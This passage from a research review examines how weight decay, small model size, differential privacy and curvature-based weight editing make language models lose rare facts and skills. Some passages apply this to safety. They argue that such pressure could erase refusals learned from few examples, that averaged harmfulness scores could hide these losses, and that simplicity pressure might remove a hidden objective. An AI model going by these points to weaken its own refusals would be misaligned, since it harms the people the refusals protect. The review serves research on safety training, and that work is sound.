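If λN is 10, the model ignores tokens that occur up to 100 times, and doubling λ raises that threshold to 400. The threshold rises with the square of the penalty, faster than under the description-length rule. In a real network, a rare token shares most of its features with common ones, so those features add no separate penalty and the threshold should be lower. The theory also adds the penalty to the loss, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly.

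A more serious limitation is that Pinto and colleagues measured the losses on the training data. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 64 sequences each, which is about 26 passes over the basic collection of 25,000 reviews if each review supplied one sequence. No model can predict 99% of the tokens in an unfamiliar film review, so these models had largely memorized the text. The results show that decay weakened their memorization of the rare tokens in those reviews, but not that it made them worse at using rare words in new text. Large models also train on far more varied data, and on most of it only once. Rare tokens are also different from rare facts, since a rare fact, such as the birth year of an obscure novelist, can consist of common tokens.

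### When stronger decay helps

Newer experiments suggest that the usual weight decay is often too weak. Han and colleagues pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of weight decay, then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on six sets of reasoning problems. The "Llama-2" models in the study are the researchers' own versions of Meta's design.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Decay with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
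|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The pretraining losses were measured on text the models had not trained on. As decay increased, the gap between these losses and the losses on training text shrank steadily. The models memorized less and, up to a point, predicted new text better. Han and colleagues tried only three decay strengths for the 4-billion-parameter model and four for the long run, so the best strengths for those two are approximate.

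In the forgetting formula, decay is always multiplied by the number of steps, which explains much of the difference between short and long runs. The short OLMo-2 run had about 14,300 steps and the long one about 100,000. Multiplying each by its best decay gives about 8,600 and 10,000. These are close, given that the two runs lowered their learning rates on different schedules. *Power Lines* (2025) also recommends a lower decay for longer runs. A decay of 1.0 in the short run therefore fades old updates only a little more than the default does in the long one. The short runs are evidence that the default was too weak for them, but they provide little evidence about pressure well beyond the best setting.

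The long run is more informative about that and closer to current practice, since developers now commonly train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, so the model gave the right token about 9% less probability on average. Before fine-tuning, its mean accuracy on five tests of language understanding and common sense was 61% at a decay of 0.1, 60% at 0.3, and 56% at 1.0. In the short runs, accuracy on the same tests did not fall, even at 1.0.

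Even so, after fine-tuning, the long-run models with decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did better on the reasoning tasks than the model with the default decay. Han and colleagues suggest several reasons. With stronger decay, simple classifiers could read a text's topic and sentiment more easily from the model's internal features. A decay of 1.0 also made the network measurably simpler. It roughly halved the effective number of dimensions in the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, while the default decay left nearly all of them intact. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these changes are only correlated with the better performance, but the stronger decay did cause the improvement, because they varied nothing else.

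These results are compatible with the evidence on rare tokens. Han and colleagues did not separate them by how often a fact or word occurred in pretraining, so average performance could have improved even if performance on rare facts and words got worse.

### Safety training after strong decay

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on five tests of language understanding and common sense and on one safety task. For the safety task, they combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety-related ones, so safety examples made up 1.5% to 9% of the data. Each model trained on the mixture three times and then responded to 100 harmful prompts. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more harmful responses.

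In a later summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report that stronger decay in pretraining improved learning on all twelve tasks, including this one, where improvement means less harmful responses. They show the safety scores only in plots, do not quantify the benefit, and leave open whether it extends to much larger models. The result is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against a simple prediction that networks with less room for detail are worse at learning to refuse.

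The test could easily have missed a loss in unusual cases. Suppose safety training hardly covered the kind of request in 5 of the 100 prompts, and strong decay changed the responses to all five from harmless to as harmful as possible. The average harmfulness score would rise by 0.2, but a drop of 0.22 on each of the other 95 prompts would more than offset that, and the model would look safer. Han and colleagues did not sort the prompts by how closely they resembled the safety examples or test whether the models had kept rare facts, which a model may need to recognize that a request is dangerous.

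The order of training also matters. These experiments applied strong weight decay before safety training, so it could make refusals easier or harder to learn but could not erase them. Someone using simplicity pressure to remove a hidden objective might instead apply it to a model that had already learned to refuse.

Ordinary weight decay during fine-tuning would put almost no pressure on those refusals. With 2,000 safety examples, fine-tuning lasted about 1,030 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. Even at a decay of 1.0, an update from the first step would shrink by at most about 1% by the end. Halving that update would take a decay of at least 67. Han and colleagues varied the decay during fine-tuning from 0 to 1.0, but on mathematics and general reasoning data, not on the safety task.

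A longer phase at a pretraining learning rate could erase most of what safety training had added to the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 1.0, about 5% would remain after 10,000 steps, unless the new data renewed it. A developer would presumably include common harmful requests in that data, so the model would recover its refusals of those. It would recover refusals that depended on one or two unusual examples only if the developer included those as well, or if the model had learned a rule that covered them. None of these weight-decay experiments tested that case.

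## Rare facts and tasks in models of limited capacity

The weight-decay experiments varied the simplicity pressure on a model without changing its size. Varying the size shows more directly what is lost when a model cannot store everything, because a small model fails to learn some things that a larger one learns from the same data. A model's capacity, the amount of information it can store about its training data, grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Whether a small model learns something depends largely on how often it occurs in the data and how much capacity it takes up. An ideal learner would make the same choices under a penalty on size as under a limit on size.

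### Invented biographies in web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of fictional people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random so that a model could learn them only by memorization. The researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, trained language models on the mixture and tested them on completing sentences about each person. Guessing would be correct 0.44% of the time.

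A model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up different shares of the data:

| Share of biographies in the data | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies to learn changed even more abruptly. It recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data, and about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%.

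Lack of capacity does not explain the failures. The five facts about each person amount to about 46 bits, so all 320,000 biographies come to about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports about 2.2 for small single-layer models. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could hold about 140 million bits, more than nine times what the biographies required. When biographies made up 80% of its data, the same model recalled 87% of the facts.

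Recall depended on the biographies' share of the training data, even when the model saw each biography equally often. In one comparison, it saw each biography about 400 times, with different amounts of web text in between. It recalled 0.5% of the facts when biographies made up 20% of the data, 40% at a 40% share, and 87% at an 80% share. Gu and colleagues then extended training at the 20% share until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. The 410-million-parameter model also failed at that share after seeing each biography about 200 times.

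Longer training helped at somewhat higher shares, but it soon became impractical as the share fell. Gu and colleagues measured how many steps the small model needed to recall 40% of the facts. At a 25% share, it needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

The same thing happened with skills that a model can apply to new cases. In one test, models had to find the largest of 30 numbers, a task with about 10^60 possible inputs. The 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, so it had learned a general procedure. But when the task made up less than a certain share of the training data, the model did not learn the procedure at all. A model can fail to learn a compact rule for the same reason it fails to store a fact, so it might also fail to learn a general rule for refusing.

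### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues compare a model of limited capacity to a person packing a knapsack, who gets the most value by choosing the items with the most value for their size. If biographies make up a share r of the training data and each fact appears with probability p within that share, using one bit of capacity to store a fact reduces the average loss by r · p.

The same bit could go toward web text instead. Loss on web text falls roughly as C + A/M^α, where M is the capacity spent on it and C, A and α are constants. Each extra bit helps less than the one before, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. The slope of the curve gives the value of the next bit, so the biographies are worth storing only if

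r · p > (1 − r) · α · A / M^(α+1)

Below this threshold, an ideal learner uses all its capacity for web text and stores no biographies, even if they would all fit. Above it, the biographies all become worth storing at about the same point, because they are equally frequent. Longer training does not change the threshold, because the learner sees more web text in proportion to the number of times it sees each biography.

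If all the training data were equally frequent and equally hard to predict, nothing would favor learning one item over another. Consistent with this, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that total memorization levels off at a model's capacity and that, as the dataset grows, the model divides this total evenly among the examples. All-or-nothing forgetting requires a mixture of common and rare material that compete for capacity.

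Real models change less abruptly than the ideal learner. With the estimates above and α = 0.283, which Gu and colleagues measured on their web text, an ideal learner that stored nothing at a 25% share would store everything at about 28%. The 70-million-parameter model recalled only 58% of the facts at a 45% share. The theory assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information and that training makes the best possible use of capacity. It therefore explains why a threshold exists better than it predicts how much a model recalls just above it.

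The inequality also gives a minimum frequency for a single fact, which falls as the model grows:

f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested how model size affects recall of rare facts, using 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency that together made up 1% of the data. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.152, where the theory predicted 1.283. At the measured exponent, halving a model's capacity raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.2, and cutting capacity to a tenth raises it about 14-fold.

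### Which features a small model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a similar rule for tasks. Their simplified network has to solve many tasks but can pass only N numbers from its input to its output. Each task depends on several features of the input, and a feature's strength is the amount of error it removes from that task when the network keeps it. If task k makes up a fraction πₖ of the data and its feature j has strength λₖⱼ, dropping that feature adds πₖ · λₖⱼ to the average error. The tasks do not share features, so these errors simply add up:

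average error = sum of πₖ · λₖⱼ over all the features that the network drops

The error is smallest when the network keeps the N features with the largest values of frequency times strength.

Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplied by the task's share of the data, the common task's first four strengths come to 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first comes to 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns four from the common task, including one that is only a sixteenth as strong as the best. It learns none from the rare task, so it does no better on that task than if it ignored the input.

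Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 such tasks, and the networks kept the features that the rule predicted. Training ten times longer did not help the narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed. When the researchers also varied how many features each task needed, frequency alone no longer predicted which tasks the networks learned first. A network could learn a simple rare task before a more complex common one, because the common task's error was spread over many weak features.

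### Interference between sightings

The rule describes what an ideal learner would end up with. Huang and colleagues also explain how training gets there, starting with a single neuron that two unrelated tasks compete for. An example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly toward that task, and each later example of the common task turns it back. If η is the learning rate, the fraction of the rare task's gain that remains after G common examples is approximately

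(1 − 2η)^G ≈ e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01, about 13% of the gain from a rare example remains after 100 common examples and less than 0.01% after 500, so the model then has to learn the next rare example almost from scratch. The gain fades exponentially, much as it would under weight decay, but here the competing examples cause the fading, and it occurs without any penalty.

This interference is weaker in wider networks. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, it makes few errors on them, so those tasks produce only weak updates that barely change the remaining neurons. What the network learns from a rare example can then last until the next one. Huang and colleagues checked this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting the missed examples together, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each group of examples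 but lost it before the next, while wide networks accumulated what they learned.

The researchers then tested the account on OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into the ordinary text, both based on 100 random words that each had a hidden value from 0 to 99. One task was to judge which of two words had the smaller value, and the other was to add their values modulo 100. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model that had only memorized the training pairs would fail.

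Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. When each batch of about 4 million tokens contained 10 to 100 comparison examples, models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, each at a different loss, while the larger ones kept improving.

Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the examples, inserting them in groups up to 100 batches apart without changing their overall number. Longer gaps led to higher losses on the task. Because only the spacing changed, this is good evidence that models lose rare knowledge between exposures.

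Huang and colleagues have less direct evidence on the cause. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the update the task needed, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and 0.00008 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. The smaller model's average was positive, so updates from ordinary text did not consistently oppose the one the task needed. They attribute the overlap to random collisions, which varied so much from batch to batch that they swamped the signal from the task. The measurement covers one task and one layer, and the experiments did not include models trained on far more data than usual.

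### Rare facts in released models

Released models also tend to recall common material better than rare material, and larger models tend to recall more of the rare material. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether the references were real and relevant. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million papers, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 papers.

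In the formula Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 of the models, dividing the number of parameters by ten reduces recall as much as dividing the number of papers on a topic by about 1,600. That is far more than the 14-fold change in frequency Gu and colleagues measured. The likely reason is that another paper on a topic mostly adds new facts rather than repeating old ones, so a model sees any one fact far fewer times than there are papers on the topic. The study by Smith and colleagues is also correlational. They had no access to the training data, and larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as data quality.

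Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model's size matters more for facts than for skills. Li tested 93 models with published parameter counts on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores. Newer models of a given size were not measurably better at recalling facts, although small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that better training can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure institution from other knowledge. If so, better training could make up for some of the skills that simplicity pressure removes, but not for isolated facts.

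### From a cap to a penalty

These experiments limited the size of the model, while simplicity pressure usually puts a price on it. For an ideal learner, the two lead to the same rule. Suppose that an item of knowledge comes up with frequency f, reduces the loss by g bits each time, and takes b bits to store. Under a cap on total size, the learner gets the most from its capacity by taking items in order of f · g / b until the model is full. With a penalty of λ per bit, storing the item reduces the loss by f · g and adds λ · b to the penalty, so the learner should store it only if

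f · g / b > λ

This is the break-even rule for description length, with a frequency in place of a count.

Each penalty corresponds to a cap. Any set of items that the penalty selects has the lowest loss possible at its size, because a set of the same size with a lower loss would also have a lower sum of loss and penalty, so the penalty would have selected it instead. Conversely, the value per bit of the last item to fit under a cap is the penalty that would have produced the same selection. Gu and colleagues treat only the cap, but their inequality already contains the equivalent penalty, which is the value of one more bit used for web text. In Huang and colleagues' networks, it is the value of the weakest common feature that the network keeps. The match is inexact when items are large and indivisible, since a cap can then leave a gap that only a less valuable item fits.

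Consider three items that a model might store:

| Item | Occurrences per million examples | Bits saved each time | Size in bits | Bits saved per million examples, per bit of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of grammar rules | 1,000 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| A list of football results | 100 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| A warning about two drugs | 2 | 6 | 20 | 0.6 |

The warning is the rarest item and has the highest value per bit. It takes few bits because the model already has concepts for both drugs and only has to store the link between them. A penalty of 0.2 or a cap of 10,020 bits removes only the football results. A penalty of 0.4 leaves only the warning. But if the model had no concept of either drug and needed 200 bits for the warning, the warning's value per bit would fall to 0.06, and it would be the first item removed.

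Under a cap, useful new knowledge about common topics can push out the warning. A fixed penalty lets the model grow to hold both, so the warning stays as long as it does not become less frequent.

### Where weight decay departs from the rule

Weight decay only loosely penalizes the number of bits a model uses, because it penalizes the squared size of the weights and leaves their number unchanged. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 1,930 parameters recalled 8.2% of a list of capital cities, and one with 6,220 recalled all of them. This threshold stayed the same in a separate experiment on regularization. These models are very small, but the result suggests that regularization doesn't necessarily have the same effect as making a model smaller.

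Han and colleagues found that raising weight decay above the usual default often improved predictions on new text. A tighter cap on capacity can never improve an ideal learner's predictions, so within that range decay must also have some other effect, such as steadying the optimization or reducing overfitting, which the knapsack argument leaves out. The knapsack analogy should work better when decay is strong enough to raise the loss on new text, because the model then loses useful knowledge.

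Training settings also affect how much a network of a given size can store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports that a model needed to be considerably larger to memorize the same facts when the search for good settings was limited. Strong weight decay could also reduce effective capacity by making training less efficient. If so, the model would not necessarily lose what has the least value per bit first.

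Weight decay might also prolong the interference of common tasks with rare ones. In Huang and colleagues' account, this interference stops once the network makes almost no errors on the common tasks. But decay keeps shrinking the weights that common tasks rely on, so those tasks keep producing updates that restore the weights. No experiment here tested whether decay has this effect, and neither Gu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues varied weight decay to see whether their thresholds changed.

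### Why the severity of a mistake does not count

Nothing in f · g / b measures how much harm a mistake would do. A model that forgets the drug warning might contribute to a death, while one that forgets a football result might annoy a fan. If the two items had the same frequency, saving and size, the learner would give them equal priority. The saving g depends on how little probability the model would otherwise give to the right words, and that probability can be very low in a trivial case and fairly high in a dangerous one.

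Even without simplicity pressure, the standard training objective favors common facts over rare ones. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that training minimizes an average loss, so a fact's expected influence on the weights is proportional to its frequency. They cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of the rare diseases in patient records, even though the prompts included the relevant signs. Rare diseases can be as serious as common ones, but they barely affect a model's average loss.

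When simplicity pressure increases, the model first loses whatever was just above the old threshold. Some of that will be trivia, and some may be knowledge the model needs to recognize an unusual danger. The model is more likely to retain a dangerous case if it can handle it with few extra bits by using concepts it already has, or if developers have included many examples of it. The danger itself helps only if someone has acted on it, for example by repeating the examples or giving them more weight in the loss. Counting every mistake about the drug warning ten times would raise the warning's value per bit from 0.6 to 6.

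### Making rare knowledge worth storing

Developers can often avoid these losses without enlarging the model, by making rare knowledge more frequent or more compact. Gu and colleagues tested two ways of doing so while keeping the biographies' share of the data fixed. The simpler one was to discard some of the biographies at random, so that the rest appeared more often. They tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and a 20% share:

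| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.42% |
| 800,000 (62.5%) | 1.22% |
| 720,000 (56.25%) | 39.81% |
| 640,000 (50%) | 37.46% |
| 320,000 (25%) | 23.53% |

The percentages appear to include the discarded biographies, since recall would otherwise be unlikely to fall as the remaining ones became more frequent. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned nearly all of that quarter. When the number of biographies rose from 720,000 to 800,000, the model lost almost everything it had learned. Adding more kinds of rare example to a fixed budget could cause the same collapse, even if no single example became harder to learn.

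Raising the biographies' share to 30% without discarding any was worse for both recall and general performance. The model still recalled only 0.45% of the facts, and its average score on five general tests was 2.1 points lower than that of a model trained without biographies, compared with 1.1 points lower when training used 720,000 biographies at the 20% share.

Discarding examples works poorly when each one covers a different danger, because the model learns nothing about the dangers left out. Gu and colleagues' other method avoids this by adding short versions of the same facts. They took Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people and condensed each to a line with a name, birth date and occupation. Because these lines are short, each fact could appear more often in the same number of training tokens. When the short lines equaled 10% of the original text, each fact appeared roughly twice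 as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared roughly three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many, with little further effect on its general performance.

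## Language models with memorization suppressed or removed

A small model loses rare facts because it lacks the capacity to store them or because common material keeps overwriting them. Researchers have also reduced memorization in language models without shrinking them. One method, differential privacy, limits how much any single example can change the model during training. Another edits a trained model by deleting the parts of its weights that memorized text relies on most. Both methods work against anything that only a few examples support, though neither directly penalizes complexity. So they give some idea of what a language model would lose if simplicity pressure were strong enough to stop it from memorizing.

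### A limit on what one example can teach

Differential privacy guarantees that the result of a computation depends very little on any one record in the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, use the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one example, and any set R of possible models,

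Pr[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

A smaller ε makes the guarantee stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Now let R be the set of models that get a particular example right, and let d′ be the dataset without that example. The two probabilities are then the ones in the memorization score. If the model would get the example right with probability p₀ without training on it,

memorization score ≤ (e^ε − 1) · p₀ + δ

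At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. An answer the model would otherwise give 1% of the time can rise to at most 7.4%, a memorization score of 0.064. If p₀ is 10%, the limit is 74%, which allows much more memorization. The guarantee is therefore tightest for answers that are very unlikely given the rest of the data, as the answers for exceptions are. Feldman points out that with ten equally likely labels, an ε of about 1.8 reduces accuracy as much as the cap of 0.5 on memorization scores in the earlier numerical cases.

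Repetition weakens the limit quickly, because k examples together can multiply the probability by up to e^(kε). Suppose a developer applied this guarantee to safety training at ε = 2, and the model would decline a certain unusual request 1% of the time without any examples of it. At most, one example could raise the refusal rate to 7.4%, two to 55%, and three to nearly 100%. Real training may fall far short of these ceilings. The limit does no harm if the model has already learned from other examples to decline the request, since p₀ is then high.

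### Clipping and noise

Developers usually get the guarantee by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples:

1. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
2. Shorten ("clip") every gradient that is longer than some maximum length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of z · C in every direction.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

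Clipping limits how far one example can push the weights, and the noise hides most of the push that remains. The model still learns common material because many examples push the weights in the same direction. The clipped gradients of 100 such examples add up to 100 times the push of one, while the noise stays the same.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that training with gradient clipping and noise can reduce accuracy much more on a small group than on a larger one. They cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits to 500, against about 6,000 for each of the other digits. An ordinary network reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s. With clipping and noise, accuracy was 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. Each batch of 256 contained two or three 8s, and the network kept getting them wrong, so their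 average gradient was still about 110 long after 60 passes over the data. Clipping reduced it to 1, about the size of the noise.

They found similar losses in judging the sentiment of tweets in African-American English and in face classification, where accuracy fell more for darker-skinned people, who made up a small part of the data. Group size was not the only factor. The private network did well on reptiles in a set of species photographs, even though that class was fairly small. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also reports that the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy on the Adult and Dutch datasets, and suggests that the complexity of each group's data matters too.

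In one of the 2019 experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained small language models to predict the next word in Reddit posts. For the private models, they limited the influence of each user instead of each post. The private and ordinary models both predicted about 18% of words correctly, but the private ones used a smaller vocabulary and favored very common words. Common words account for most correct predictions, so this difference hardly affected average accuracy.

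### VaultGemma

Google used the method throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee treats copies as separate sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The more documents a fact appears in, the less the method suppresses it.

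The training settings give a rough idea of how much repetition it takes to overcome the noise. Training lasted 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, so each sequence in the 13-trillion-token dataset came up about four times. With z = 0.614 and a constant learning rate, the noise along any one direction would add up over the run to about 0.614 × √100,000 ≈ 194 times the maximum length of a clipped gradient. One sequence could contribute up to about four times that maximum, so about 50 sequences would have to push in the same direction to match the noise. In real training, later gradients correct some of the noise, but the estimate shows why a passage seen in only one sequence leaves so little trace.

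Sinha and colleagues tested for recitation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched, either exactly or with up to 10% of it changed. All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which had no such guarantee, recited some passages.

VaultGemma recites some text that is common enough. Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested it in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on the same mixture. This is consistent with Google's result, because with five copies and ε = 2 the guarantee would allow the probability of an output to grow about 22,000-fold. The researchers could not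 check how often the passages occur in VaultGemma's own training data, which Google has not released.

### Facts and other benchmarks

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the last column gives VaultGemma's advantage over random guessing as a share of Gemma 3's.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Guessing | Share kept |
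|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2% | 39.8% | About 0% | 28% |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 26.5% | 38.3% | 25% | 11% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 25% | 58% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 25% | 39% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 50% | 66% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | 33% | 80% |
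| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 50% | 64% |

Judging by the raw scores, fact recall seems to have suffered far more than anything else, since TriviaQA fell by 72% and no other score fell by more than 36%. The contrast is weaker after allowing for guessing. VaultGemma did barely better than chance on the hard science questions, which require both knowledge and reasoning, and it lost most of the advantage over chance on HellaSwag, which has little to do with obscure facts. Its BoolQ score also overstates its ability, because always answering "yes" would score about 62%.

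VaultGemma is thus a generally weaker model, and Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scores higher than one of those models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, on TriviaQA (11.2% against 6.0%) but lower on HellaSwag (39.1% against 47.9%). Noise interferes with learning general patterns as well as with memorization, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of preventing memorization. Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in its training data and design.

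Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, added Gemma 2 2B to the comparison. This model was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles, had it write the articles, and used another language model to check the individual claims against the originals.

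| Article topics | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% |

The share of correct claims fell by about a fifth, much less than the TriviaQA score, perhaps because an article can contain many general statements while a trivia question has one specific answer. VaultGemma made more false claims instead of simply leaving out what it had failed to learn.

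Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With noise at ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. These thresholds apply only to this small experiment, which had five facts at each frequency. VaultGemma learned some facts under a much stricter guarantee, helped by very large batches that dilute the noise. The results still agree with the earlier evidence that stronger suppression raises the number of times a fact must appear.

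Google has since applied differential privacy to later stages of training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data. Ramesh and colleagues' experiments suggest how this would affect rare material. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. On AI topics, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The private model had learned nothing measurable about those topics, but its knowledge from pretraining was about as accurate as the ordinarily fine-tuned model's. Noise during safety training might therefore prevent a model from learning unusual refusals while leaving its older knowledge intact.

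Average text prediction, the usual measure of progress, might not have revealed the problem. On many science topics, the private model at ε = 16 predicted the text of the articles better on average than the ordinary model did, but it made more false claims when it wrote about them.

### Why memorized directions look flat

Editing a trained model avoids the general weakness that comes with noisy training. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish memorization from more general abilities in a model's weights by using curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, a step of size s in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ · c · s².

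The loss on a single memorized passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact match. But when the loss is averaged over many passages, directions in the weights used for memorization look flatter than directions used in every passage. Suppose one direction helps the model recite only one passage, with a curvature of 1,000 on that passage and zero on all others. Its average curvature over a million passages is 0.001. Another direction helps with grammar in every passage and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average curvature is 1, a thousand times higher.

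This average is a frequency multiplied by an effect, much like the f · g in the rule for a model of limited capacity. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove things that come up rarely, unless each occurrence has a very large effect.

Computing the curvature exactly is impractical, because a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of weights to consider. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which works on one weight matrix W at a time:

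1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. Record the signals a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output.
2. Average the products a·aᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products g·gᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the main directions of each (the eigenvectors). Let vⱼ be a direction of A with strength μⱼ, and uᵢ a direction of G with strength λᵢ.
4. Treat each pair as one component of W. Its weight is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢ · μⱼ.
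5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

A component therefore ranks highly if its input signals are strong across the text and its output matters to the predictions. For example, if the λ values are 8 and 2 and the μ values are 7 and 3, the four curvatures are 56, 24, 14 and 6, and keeping at least 60% of the total means keeping the first two. Deleting a component raises the loss by about ½ · λᵢ · μⱼ · Cᵢⱼ², where Cᵢⱼ is the component's weight, but the ranking doesn't include the size of that weight. The edit can therefore delete a fairly flat component with a large weight when deleting a sharper one with a tiny weight would raise the loss less.

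The separation between memorized and ordinary text is also gradual. At one layer of the edited language model, OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the input directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to ordinary ones, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary passages. Both kinds of text activate both kinds of direction, so no cutoff could remove memorization alone.

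### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues edited three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the weight matrices in each.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
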